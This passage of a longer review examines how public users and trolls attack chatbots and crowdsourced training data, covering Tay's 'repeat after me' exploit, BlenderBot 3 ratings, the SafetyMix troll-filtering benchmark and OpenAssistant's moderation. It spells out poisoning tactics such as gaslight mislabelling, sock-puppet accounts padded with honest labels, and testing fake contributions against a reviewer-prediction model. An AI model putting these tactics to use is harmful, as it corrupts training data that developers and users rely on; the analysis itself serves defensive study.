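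Dictated text could still have poisoned Tay if the bot had stored and reused it. Thomas first wrote that this had happened. Later that day he looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim. Microsoft was deleting offensive tweets, so he could have missed some examples.

He also tried to find out where the command came from. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he suggests that Microsoft reused rules from ALICE, a free chatbot library that dates back to the 1990s, and forgot to remove this one. flyingpenguin calls this "scientific proof", but it is unproven. The public version of ALICE echoed whatever followed "repeat this", but it answered "repeat after me" with three dots.

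Tay also wrote offensive posts that no user had dictated. In the most famous case, during an otherwise dull conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives this as an example of Tay repeating, unprompted, language picked up from trolls. The reply could also have come from the data that Microsoft trained Tay on before the launch.

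*TayAndYou*, an essay on Smerity.com, argues that Tay was "toxic before human contact" and may not have learned anything after the launch. It shows a reply that copied a month-old tweet word for word, but this is only one example, and the reply was witty rather than offensive. However, the trolls can't have taught Tay the line "If it's textable, its sextable", because BuzzFeed's reporter, who had early access, received it in the week before the launch.

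The Gervais reply may also just be nonsense, since a program that strings together words on related topics will sometimes produce something vile by accident. Thomas points out that the same sentence pattern could have produced "Ricky Gervais learn religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity", which nobody would have found offensive.

Tay's posts also did not drift steadily in one direction. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also wrote "i love feminism now". The Verge found similarly contradictory remarks about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, that users had not dictated. This looks more like a bot drawing on a large, mixed collection of text than one whose output a hostile campaign had changed, although Tay could have picked up some of the hostile remarks that day.

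Tracing each reply to its source in Tay's logs would settle the matter, but Microsoft has never published that evidence. Thomas quotes a developer who used logs to trace a different chatbot's racist remarks to one particularly abusive user. The remarks had started a day or two after he switched the bot on. He left it running, and months later it still occasionally said something racist. So one person can be enough to teach a chatbot abuse through conversation.

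Outsiders have had to guess how Tay worked. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described Tay as recording, slicing and reassembling users' words, and thought "learning" was the wrong word for it. According to a news report kept by the AI Incident Database, Dennis Mortensen, who ran an AI scheduling company, thought Tay had probably kept adding its own conversations to the text it drew on. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, called it a search engine with no AI.

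The closest thing to official confirmation came in 2020, when Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE released a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which Law describes. In the entry on Tay, they class the case as poisoning and state that the bot used its Twitter conversations as training data. Microsoft ought to know how Tay was trained, but the source listed for the entry is Lee's statement, in which he wrote only that Microsoft expected "the AI to get better and better" through more interaction.

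Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users will quickly find a way to make a public chatbot repeat them. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay's model changed at all, so the incident is of little use for judging how fast hostile conversation can change a model.

### Why XiaoIce fared better

Microsoft had reason to expect a better reception. Its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had been running since 2014 with no comparable scandal, and Lee said it had an audience of about 40 million. Vanian had reported 15 million two days earlier, perhaps counting only users of the social network Weibo. Lee wrote that Tay was a first attempt to see whether such a bot would do as well in a "radically different cultural environment".

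Users' good manners alone are unlikely to have protected XiaoIce for two years, since many of its tens of millions of users must have tried to make it say something awful. Some people nevertheless concluded that culture made the difference, either because Chinese users were kinder or because American trolls were worse. *The New York Times*, quoted in Santa Clara University's comparison of XiaoIce and Tay, described people turning to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job.

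Study Breaks, a student magazine, offers another common explanation, which is censorship. Chinese users risk more by posting political provocations, and platforms remove many of them. This could explain a lack of extremist politics, but it explains a lack of sexual insults less well. Censorship would also make any embarrassing replies harder for outsiders to find, so XiaoIce's record may look cleaner than it was.

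The setting may matter more. People who confide in a bot about a broken heart have little reason to make it repeat slurs, since nobody else will see the result. On Twitter, Tay's replies were public, so users could show off the offensive ones. Tay also ran on Kik and GroupMe, but the posts that caused the scandal came from Twitter. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because offensive replies in private chats would rarely have reached a journalist. The contrast is also imperfect because XiaoIce was available on Weibo, where posts can be public.

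The simplest possibility is that XiaoIce had no equivalent of "repeat after me", in which case one careless feature would explain much of the contrast. Microsoft has not said whether XiaoIce had such a command, and the two bots differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### Who was responsible

Lee called the incident an attack, but he wrote that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He argued that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that AI developers have to improve their systems with many people, "often in public forums".

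In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky reject this defence. They had warned since 2008 about what they call learning software, programs that change themselves in response to their interactions. Developers can't know how such a program will behave after release, but the three argue that this is no excuse. In their view, developers should expect it to go wrong and limit the damage in advance, and it is reckless to release it without a clear sense of what it might become.

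There had also been a more specific warning, when an automated Coca-Cola account ended up tweeting passages from *Mein Kampf* (Ingram, 2016). Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Tay had insulted by name, argued that a company releasing a bot on Twitter should have planned for abuse. Quinn had been a frequent target of abuse there for years.

Miller and colleagues think that Microsoft should at least have had people watching Tay for its first 24 hours. They argue that the public would then have seen none of the offensive posts, and that the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded. This would have worked only if someone read each post before it went out. At 100 posts a minute and five seconds per post, nine people at a time could have handled the average load. Replies would have been a little slower, and busy periods would have needed more staff.

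Their broader argument depends on the assumption that Tay learned its bad behaviour. If a leftover command was the main cause, Tay failed much as ordinary software does, and ordinary testing could have caught the problem. Thomas draws this conclusion and blames poor quality control. His explanation makes Microsoft's oversight harder to excuse and Tay a weaker example of the dangers specific to software that learns.

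The trolls are still at fault, because they knew what they were doing. But an essay from the Future of Life Institute points out that blaming mainly the users is impractical when a system really does learn, because it can be hard to tell where it learned something. Its bad behaviour might come from thousands of small contributions, none of which is clearly at fault. When a user dictated Tay's words, the source is easy to identify because the user's message appears directly above Tay's.

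Whether the remedies proposed in 2016 would have worked also depends on the cause. Hammond lists several, including a list of forbidden terms, a rule against learning from a single user, and a ban on using newly learned material in public. A list of forbidden terms would have blocked the Gervais reply and many dictated slurs, but not an insult in ordinary words. The restrictions on learning would not have stopped dictation or removed nasty material from the original training data. The single-user rule would also have done little against a crowd from 4chan.

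Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft took it down again and in December released a successor, Zo, which refused to discuss politics or religion and could end the conversation with "im better than u bye" if a user persisted. Zo still told a reporter that the Quran was very violent. Avoiding whole subjects also made Zo less useful to people who wanted to discuss them, and it gave Microsoft no way to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls, as Meta later tried to do with BlenderBot 3.

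## Meta's BlenderBot 3: separating helpful users from trolls

In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot for the American public. Unlike Zo, it talked about almost anything. Meta invited users to rate its replies, planned to train the next version on those ratings, and worked on methods to decide which users to trust. The bot was soon out of date, but Meta published the conversations, ratings and experiments, so outsiders know far more about BlenderBot 3 than about Tay.

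### A public test

BlenderBot 3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and remember things from earlier conversations. A safety classifier checked each reply and substituted a canned one if the reply looked offensive. Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could say what was wrong. Users had to be adults in the United States and agree not to provoke the bot into offensive statements on purpose.

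The agreement didn't help much. Four days after the launch, Meyer wrote in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (2022) that the bot had turned offensive almost immediately and that some of its replies were antisemitic. Joelle Pineau, the head of Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the experiment in a note added to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She argued that chatbots can't become robust without public tests, and reported that users had flagged only 0.11% of replies as inappropriate. Users' ratings can't have caused the early offensive replies, because Meta had only just begun to collect ratings and had not yet trained the bot on them.

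*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the data that Meta later released. The dataset contains over 353,000 conversations, with 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback, from people who had agreed to share them. The researchers classified about 30% of the conversations as adversarial, meaning the user was testing the bot's limits or being abusive.

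The share counted as adversarial depends heavily on the threshold. The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. In a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, one flagged message is therefore enough, even if it is a false alarm. The average conversation had 23 messages. Across the 227,637 conversations they analysed, the 5% threshold classifies 26% of conversations, or 29% of the users' messages, as adversarial. A 2% threshold would raise the share of conversations to 42%, and a 1% threshold would raise it to 47%.

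The amount of abuse also depended on publicity. The few users Meta recruited through advertisements before the launch were much less hostile than the people who arrived after the press coverage. The later users talked a lot about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. Xu and colleagues contrast this with LIGHT, an earlier Meta game in which people got points for playing a character well and most users behaved. Like the difference between Tay and XiaoIce, this suggests that a bot's setting affects how people treat it, though people who choose to play a fantasy game may also differ from those who go looking for a chatbot in the news.

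### What the ratings were worth

In the analysed conversations, only 31% of users gave feedback, and they rated fewer than one reply in twenty. One reason may be that users had to interrupt the conversation to judge a message, as Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) found when they watched 40 people use the bot for *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*. One participant said they wouldn't evaluate the chat until it was over.

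Xu and colleagues checked the ratings by having three paid crowdworkers judge each of several thousand rated replies and taking the majority view. The table shows how often the crowdworkers called a reply good.

| What the user did | Replies that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Gave a thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| Gave no feedback | 82.5% |
| Flagged it as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Flagged it as inappropriate | 45.8% |
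| Flagged it as off-topic | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers found fault with 54% of the replies flagged as inappropriate, so they considered nearly half of them fine. The flags still carry some information, since crowdworkers found fault with only 17.5% of the unrated replies. A thumbs-up is less informative because most replies were good anyway.

Trolls probably account for only a small part of the disagreement. Crowdworkers judged 50% of the replies flagged as inappropriate in adversarial conversations to be good, compared with 44% in standard ones. If false flags came mainly from hostile users, the gap should be much wider. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from these users was genuine, so people who insult a chatbot may still rate it honestly. People also differ about what is inappropriate, so a user who took offence at a reply wasn't necessarily wrong, even if two out of three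 crowdworkers found it acceptable.

Users also failed to flag most of the bad replies. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of a sample of the bot's replies to be inappropriate, about ten times the share that users flagged. Pineau's figure of 0.11% is therefore a poor measure of how often the bot gave inappropriate replies.

### SafetyMix

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark called SafetyMix. The task is to train a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from a mixture of honest users ("helpers") and trolls. The trolls are simulated because nobody knows for certain which users are lying in real data.

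The messages came from an existing collection of 30,000 that crowdworkers had written. Half were ordinary. For the other half, the crowdworkers had tried to write messages that a classifier would misjudge, such as an insult without any rude words. For each experiment, Ju and colleagues drew 200 training messages and divided them among imaginary users with about ten each. They kept the training set this small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. Helpers supplied half of the data, always with correct labels, and one kind of troll supplied the other half:

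- Ordinary trolls submit ordinary messages and give 80% of them the wrong label.
- Master trolls do the same with messages that are hard to judge.
- Lazy trolls label 80% of their messages at random, as a bored annotator might.
- Safe trolls mark everything as safe, and unsafe trolls mark everything as unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls submit only subtle unsafe messages, and mark them all as safe.

Ju and colleagues then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, of which 100 were unsafe. They averaged the error rates for safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that called everything safe would get an error rate of 50%, not 10%.

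The classifier had an error rate of 4% when all of its training data came from helpers. When ordinary trolls supplied half of the data, about 40% of all the labels were wrong and the error rate rose to 31%. Removing every troll message would lower it only to 8%, because the classifier would then have much less data to learn from. A filter could therefore lower the error rate by at most 23 percentage points here.

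### Filtering by message, by user and by both

All the filters start by checking each label against a prediction:

1. Split the training messages into several parts and set one part aside.
2. Train a classifier on the rest, and have it predict the labels of the messages in the part set aside.
3. Repeat this for the other parts, so that every message gets a prediction from a classifier that didn't train on it.
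4. Compare each prediction with the user's label.

Filtering by message removes every message on which the two disagree. Filtering by user removes everything a user submitted if disagreements exceed some share of that user's messages. Filtering by both removes the worst users entirely, then removes any remaining messages on which the two disagree. With both filters and a cut-off of half, a user with seven disagreements in ten messages would lose all ten, and a user with two would keep eight.

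A user's record helps because a single prediction is weak evidence. The classifiers learned from some of the trolls' labels too, so their predictions are often wrong. Suppose they are right 70% of the time. They will then disagree with 30% of a helper's labels and 62% of the labels from an ordinary troll, who is wrong 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 when the troll is wrong and the prediction right, plus 0.2 × 0.3 when the reverse is true). If the classifiers' errors are independent, a rule that removes users with at least five disagreements in ten messages catches 87% of ordinary trolls and only 15% of helpers.

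Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method that combines the two kinds of evidence into one score for each message:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

f is the probability that the prediction assigns to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the same user's other messages. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the message itself gets, so at α = 1 the user's other messages have no effect. The paper at one point gives α = 0 for this case, which contradicts its formula. The filter removes messages whose score falls below a threshold.

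Suppose two users submit the same sarcastic remark and both mark it as safe. The classifier gives "safe" a probability of 45%, so f is 0.45. The first user's other labels mostly match the predictions, with an average of 0.9. The second user's average is 0.3. With α at 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the scores are:

- First user: 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.675, so the filter keeps the message.
- Second user: 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.375, so the filter removes it.

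If α were 1, both messages would score 0.45 and the filter would remove both. The first user's good record would not prevent removal if they marked an obvious slur as safe and f was 0.05, because the score would be 0.475, just low enough for removal. The second user can still contribute, because a label with an f of 0.9 would score 0.6.

The next table gives the classifier's error rate for each method and each kind of troll.

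| Trolls in the data | No filter | By message | By user | By both | Combined score | All troll messages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
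| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Filtering by both was the best method in most rows. With ordinary trolls, it cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, which is most of the possible improvement. To do this it removed a lot of data, including 83% of the troll messages, but nearly half of what it removed was not from trolls. Filtering by message caught only 68% of the troll messages, and a similar share of what it removed was not from trolls.

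User-based methods worked best only when they also looked at the individual message, although Ju and colleagues summarize their results without that qualification. Filtering by user alone did worse than filtering by message against ordinary trolls. The researchers explain that filtering by user alone is too severe because it also throws away a troll's correct labels. It also makes bigger mistakes, since misjudging one user means keeping ten bad messages or losing ten good ones.

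### Why gaslight trolls got through

No filter improved on plain training against gaslight trolls, and most did considerably worse. The best method, soft bootstrapping, only matched plain training's 21%. It keeps every message and blends each user's label with the classifier's own prediction during training.

The filters need a classifier that can detect wrong labels. In this setting helpers submit only ordinary messages, so every subtle insult in the training data comes from a troll and is labeled "safe". A classifier trained on this data learns to predict "safe" for such messages, as the troll did. The troll's record doesn't help either, because it consists of ten predictions with the same mistake. If f is 0.8 for each of a troll's messages, the combined score is 0.8 for any α.

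The filter also removes helpers' messages. When Ju and colleagues filtered by message, they caught just 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71% of the messages they removed came from helpers. Filtering by user caught 63% of the troll messages and removed none from helpers, yet it gave the highest error rate in the table, 38%, which doesn't fit this explanation.

The 21% probably also understates the harm, because the 1,000 test messages were all ordinary and gaslight trolls mislabel subtle messages. A classifier trained on their labels could get a passable score on the test and still let through most of the insults the trolls wanted it to accept.

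A few correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse would give the classifier something to compare the falsely labelled ones with. These labels have to come from people who understand the messages, such as paid annotators or, as Ju and colleagues suggest, other users who police the trolls as editors do on Wikipedia.

### Real users and BlenderBot 3x

Ju and colleagues also tested the combined score on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations, in which crowdworkers had marked the bad messages. The score identified these more accurately when it took the user's other messages into account, since somebody who is rude in one message is likely to be rude in the next. But the test covered rude or nonsensical messages, not false ratings. A user's other messages may be less useful for detecting false ratings, because a person who wants to corrupt a model has good reason to be polite.

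The larger test was BlenderBot 3x, which Meta trained on the public's conversations. Xu and colleagues built a reward model to predict whether people would call a reply good. When trained on users' ratings alone, the model predicted correctly 80.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.0% after they removed the ratings of every user who disagreed with the predictions too often.

This gain of 1.3 points is much smaller than the 19 points the best filter gained in SafetyMix. Real users probably gave far fewer deliberately false ratings than a population that is half trolls. There was also less data on each user. Conversations with any ratings had about 2.5 on average, while SafetyMix gave each user about ten messages. Under the same assumptions as before, removing users with at least two disagreements in three ratings would remove 68% of ordinary trolls and 22% of helpers, which is not much better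 than judging each rating separately.

Paying people was more effective than filtering volunteers. A reward model trained on just 1,931 crowdworker labels was right 82.5% of the time, slightly better than one trained on about 80,000 unfiltered user ratings. With 19,312 crowdworker labels it reached 88.8%, and adding all the user ratings raised that to only 88.9%. The comparison favored crowdworkers, because accuracy meant agreement with other crowdworkers. If users wanted different things from a chatbot than crowdworkers did, their preferences would count as errors.

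Meta then used the reward model to label the bot's replies in the collected conversations, including the great majority that no user had rated. A new safety classifier also checked the replies. Meta trained the model to make good replies more likely, and used a method called Cringe loss for the bad ones. Cringe loss makes each word of a bad reply less likely compared with another word that the model might have used at that point.

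The researchers applied a user filter at this stage too. They discarded the replies labelled as good from the conversations of any user who had written anything unsafe. They could keep the replies labelled as bad, since an abusive conversation provides useful examples of what not to say.

The researchers ran this process three times. Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies to be good, compared with 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% for the three successive rounds of BlenderBot 3x. The share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Ratings from users of the public site also improved, though less clearly. Users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new bot's replies, up from 2.12%, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

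These results show that a company can improve a chatbot with conversations from the public, trolls included. It's unclear how much the user filter contributed, because the comparison includes no version of BlenderBot 3x trained without it. The crowdworkers also compared the bots only on conversations that had been safe up to that point, so their comparison didn't test how the new bot handled abuse.

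In experiments on a smaller version with 3 billion parameters, training the bot to imitate everything users had written reduced the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good from 83% to 79%. Training on labelled replies raised the share to 90% but did not improve safety. In the most hostile conversations, 59.8% of its replies were safe, compared with 64.2% before. Explicitly teaching the bot to change the subject in unsafe conversations, but not in safe ones, raised that figure above 99%.

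BlenderBot 3x had no lasting place among public chatbots. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four months after BlenderBot 3, and Meta turned to its Llama models. Meta archived ParlAI, the project's code library, on 3 November 2023 and made it read-only, according to the notice on ParlAI's *General Discussions* page. In 2025, other Meta researchers returned to the idea of learning from users' reactions.

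### Trolls who open new accounts

Judging users by their records assumes that trolls are repeat offenders. Ju and colleagues built this assumption into SafetyMix, where each troll submits about ten messages under one identity. They didn't test what happens when a troll opens a new account after every message.

In that case there are no other messages to average, so g has no value and the developer has to choose one. If new users start at 0.8, the doubtful remark from the earlier example scores 0.625 and gets through, and a troll can recover a good reputation at any time by starting again as a new user. If they start at 0.3, the remark scores 0.375 and the troll fails, but honest newcomers lose their doubtful messages too. If the developer ignores the record for new users, the method becomes filtering by message, which would have an error rate of about 19% against ordinary trolls in SafetyMix,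 compared with 15% for the combined score.

A developer could ignore each user's labels until that user had built up a record. A patient attacker would then give nine honest labels from each account before giving a false one. If the honest labels averaged 0.9, the filter would keep any false label with an f above 0.1. Planting 100 false labels this way would take 100 accounts, plus 900 honest labels that a language model could supply. The accounts would cost $26 in total, based on the 26 cents that the Cambridge researchers found for a fake American phone verification.

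## OpenAssistant: a training set written and ranked by volunteers

In 2023, a volunteer project called OpenAssistant collected conversations for training chatbots and published them for anyone to use. More than 13,500 people wrote prompts and replies in 35 languages. They also reviewed and ranked each other's messages, which resembles Ju and colleagues' earlier suggestion that users could police trolls.

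OpenAssistant began in January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI's training recipe needed example answers and rankings from people, and companies mostly kept such data to themselves. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that most open alternatives consisted of text generated by language models. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, hosted the project and hoped to build an assistant that could run on one high-end consumer graphics card.

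### How a conversation grew

Volunteers wrote both sides of nearly every conversation. Each conversation was a tree, because a message could have several replies. If the opening prompt asked why nobody can divide by zero, two volunteers might each answer as the assistant, and a third might play the user and reply to one of the answers with a follow-up question.

The website handed out one small task at a time, so nobody had to finish a whole tree:

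1. A volunteer writes an opening prompt, and others review it. If they judge it to be spam or unsuitable, the tree ends there.
2. Other volunteers add replies, playing either the assistant or the user. Each reply also goes to reviewers, who label it for spam, rule-breaking and quality.
3. Volunteers who see two or more answers to the same message rank them from best to worst.

The platform's settings changed over time. Under the settings listed in the paper's online version (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), each message needed three reviews and each answer needed three rankings. A message could have at most two replies, and a tree was complete at about nine messages.

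Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the project held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Answering them was harder, since a good answer often took some research. In the first release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversation trees consisted of a single unanswered prompt, and only 10,968 trees were complete.

Most of the work OpenAssistant's volunteers did was checking messages. They completed over 625,000 tasks and wrote 152,867 messages, or about four tasks per message. Three reviews per message is still few compared with Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify pictures of galaxies. Galaxy Zoo collects more than 40 answers per picture and gives almost no weight to its least consistent contributors, according to *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025). Forty reviews per message would have required about ten times as many tasks, and checking the facts in an answer takes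 longer than classifying a galaxy.

### Merging the rankings

People who rank the same answers often disagree. OpenAssistant combined their rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987:

1. For each pair of answers, count how many people preferred one to the other.
2. Sort the majority preferences from strongest to weakest.
3. Accept them in that order, but skip any that contradicts the ones already accepted.

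Majority preferences can contradict each other even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose seven people rank answers A, B and C. Three choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. Five of the seven then prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. No single order can satisfy all three majorities, so the method accepts the two larger ones and skips the third, which gives the order A, B, C.

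With the published limit of two replies per message, ranked pairs is an ordinary majority vote among three people, so two colluders could decide it. The merged order also omits how close the vote was, so 2–1 and 3–0 results give a reward model the same training signal. Tideman designed ranked pairs so that adding near-copies of an option would not change the outcome, but the method counts every ranking equally and so has no defence against one person who votes from several accounts.

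### Points and the Trollboard

Volunteers earned points instead of money, and they got more for writing an assistant's answer than for writing a prompt. Many of the points came later, if other people ranked the answer highly and didn't mark it as spam. Volunteers could also lose points for bad work. Daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards showed who had the most points.

Delayed points reward quality better than a flat payment per task, but they measure whether reviewers liked the answer. A confident false answer could earn more points than a hesitant correct one if nobody checked the facts. To prevent this, the guidelines included instructions to rank an admission of ignorance above a wrong answer and to ignore length, but the page for writing answers had a progress bar that encouraged people to write more.

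Moderators had their own leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. This helped a few moderators watch thousands of contributors. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written. Deleting a message also removed all the replies below it, including good ones.

The platform made some of these decisions automatically. A message needed an acceptance score of at least 0.6, which would mean two approvals out of three if each reviewer voted yes or no. If trolls made up 5% of reviewers and the platform assigned reviewers at random, trolls would have a majority on 0.7% of messages. If they made up 20%, they would have a majority on about 10%. The platform also deleted any reply with more than four red flags, so five accounts working together could probably have removed a good answer.

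Some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT, although the guidelines forbade it. Moderators banned those they caught and deleted their work. The project also searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can't have caught every pasted answer.

### What got through, and who wrote it

OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* covers the project up to November 2023 and contains 208,584 messages. Reviewers or moderators rejected 19,296 of them, about 9%. Many of the rejected messages were merely poor or had the wrong language tag, so this figure does not measure trolling.

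To test the moderation, Köpf and colleagues ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 74,781 messages from the first release. The 3,422 messages that volunteers and moderators had deleted had an average score of 4.6%, against 1.0% for the rest. The researchers take this as evidence that moderation worked. But if the scores were accurate probabilities, about 160 of the deleted messages and about 700 of the remaining ones would be toxic. Some of the 700 may belong in the dataset, since an assistant has to learn to answer rude users politely.

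A few "power users" wrote a significant share of the data. Köpf and colleagues show this in a graph but give no percentage, and they warn that these users' values and interests are probably over-represented.

The volunteers also seem to have been unlike the general public. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. But the respondents were only about 2% of all volunteers, and the project recruited them through its channel on Discord, a chat service, so the most active members were more likely to be included. The figures for all volunteers could be quite different.

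English and Spanish account for 64% of the messages in the second release, while only 14 messages are in Hindi. Köpf and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to promotion by well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning.

### How good the models were

In the first draft of the paper, Kilcher and colleagues reported that people preferred their 12-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT in 48.3% of comparisons, leaving out ties. They gave a margin of error of 1.28 percentage points, which assumes that all 5,889 votes were independent. But the votes came from 348 submissions, so the real uncertainty was larger.

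The published paper uses standard tests instead. In the table, Falcon and LLaMA are existing models that OpenAssistant trained further. Other language models judge the answers for the Vicuna rating, and HumanEval is a programming test. Higher scores are better on all the tests.

| Model | Vicuna rating | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Falcon, top-ranked conversations only | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
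| Falcon, with other datasets added | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA, imitating the volunteers | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA, with reinforcement learning added | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

One OpenAssistant model beat ChatGPT on the Vicuna rating, but all of them scored far below it on the other two tests. The models seem to have learned from the volunteers' data how to sound like good assistants more than how to solve problems. On a set of general language tests, training on the data raised Falcon's score from 72.3 to 74.0 and left the 12-billion-parameter model's score unchanged at 60.3.

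Reinforcement learning helped on some tests and hurt on others. Köpf and colleagues suspect this was partly because volunteers had ranked answers written by people. OpenAI's annotators had ranked answers written by the model OpenAI was training, so its reward model learned to score the kinds of mistakes such a model makes.

Kilcher announced the project's end in a video on 24 October 2023. In Willison's (2023) summary, the team considered the project a success because others had used the data, but could no longer justify the work of running and moderating the website. Contributions had also slowed. Volunteers had produced about 161,000 messages by the first release in April, but only 47,000 more in the following seven months.

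### Later projects

A dataset that stops growing soon becomes outdated, because both chatbots and what people want from them change. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, argue for open data that keeps growing. They built a browser extension that records users' ordinary conversations with chatbots and lets users rate them. It waits 24 hours before uploading so that users can delete what they want to keep private. This takes much less effort than writing example answers. The researchers admit that the extension had few users, and most of the 2.3 million conversations in their collection came from older datasets.

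*The Future of Open Human Feedback*, a 2024 proposal by Don-Yehiya and a larger group, calls for an ecosystem of open feedback that borrows from open-source software and citizen science. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) write in *compar:IA* that the French government's platform of the same name follows this approach. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer, as on the better-known Chatbot Arena. By February 2026 they had cast more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of prompts were in French.

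compar:IA has no accounts, points or leaderboards of contributors. Termignon and colleagues think that votes without rewards are more likely to be spontaneous. But the site keeps only short-term session IDs, so it can't have a Trollboard, and a troll who comes back the next day looks like a new visitor. It also collects no information on age or occupation, so nobody can correct for an unrepresentative crowd. And because models wrote the answers, there are legal limits on reuse: others may not train on those from proprietary models. OpenAssistant largely avoided this problem by having people write the answers.

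Aya, a project led by the research community of the AI company Cohere, also awarded points but changed what they rewarded. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new example earned two points, while rating and editing an existing one earned up to three. Volunteers could therefore repair a weak answer that OpenAssistant's reviewers could only have rejected, though the points may also have encouraged unnecessary edits. Aya's 2,997 registered users, 68.1% of whom were male, produced about 204,000 examples in 65 languages. More than half of the contributions came from Asia and 27% from Africa, possibly because people volunteer more readily when existing models serve their language badly. An interviewee in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) likewise said that researchers in Thailand were keen to help because good Thai datasets were scarce.

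Other projects ask more of each contributor. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) hired annotators through a company, had them explain 28% of their choices in writing, and removed more than 350 who failed checks. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a set of test questions from 260 contributors, requires another contributor who knows both languages to review every accepted item.

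*MonitrLLM* (2026) instead criticizes large open collections for treating conversations as generic data and rarely letting a community define what a good answer is for its members. The criticism is only partly fair to OpenAssistant, which invited volunteers to propose changes to its guidelines.

### What openness gives away

OpenAssistant published its code and guidelines along with the data. Every message in the second release has a user ID, so outsiders can calculate how much the most active people wrote, or train a model without a suspicious contributor's messages. A separate file contains the rejected messages. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes that most public datasets, by contrast, include no information about spammers, which makes it hard to test spam filters.

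Outsiders can also catch the organisers' mistakes. OpenAssistant describes its main file as free of spam and deleted messages, but the statistics on the same page list 4,376 deleted messages, and anyone can download the file to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard test questions, paid the public to report errors after its release because its reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

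But by the time somebody finds a planted falsehood through such checks, developers may have already trained models on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also warn that people keep old copies of a dataset after its publishers remove something from it.

Attackers can read the same material. A volunteer who knows which phrases the ChatGPT filter looks for can delete them. A more ambitious attacker could use the accepted and rejected messages to train a program that predicts what reviewers will let through, then test fake contributions on it before submitting any. This is why the reCAPTCHA team advised sites to hide how they detect cheats.

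How much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works depends on the defence. A list of phrases is almost useless once it is public, but three randomly assigned reviewers still hinder an attacker who knows about them, because the attacker needs to control a large share of the accounts. OpenAssistant would also have struggled to keep its reviewing process secret, since anyone could join and see how it worked. Openness therefore probably helped the project's defenders more than its attackers.

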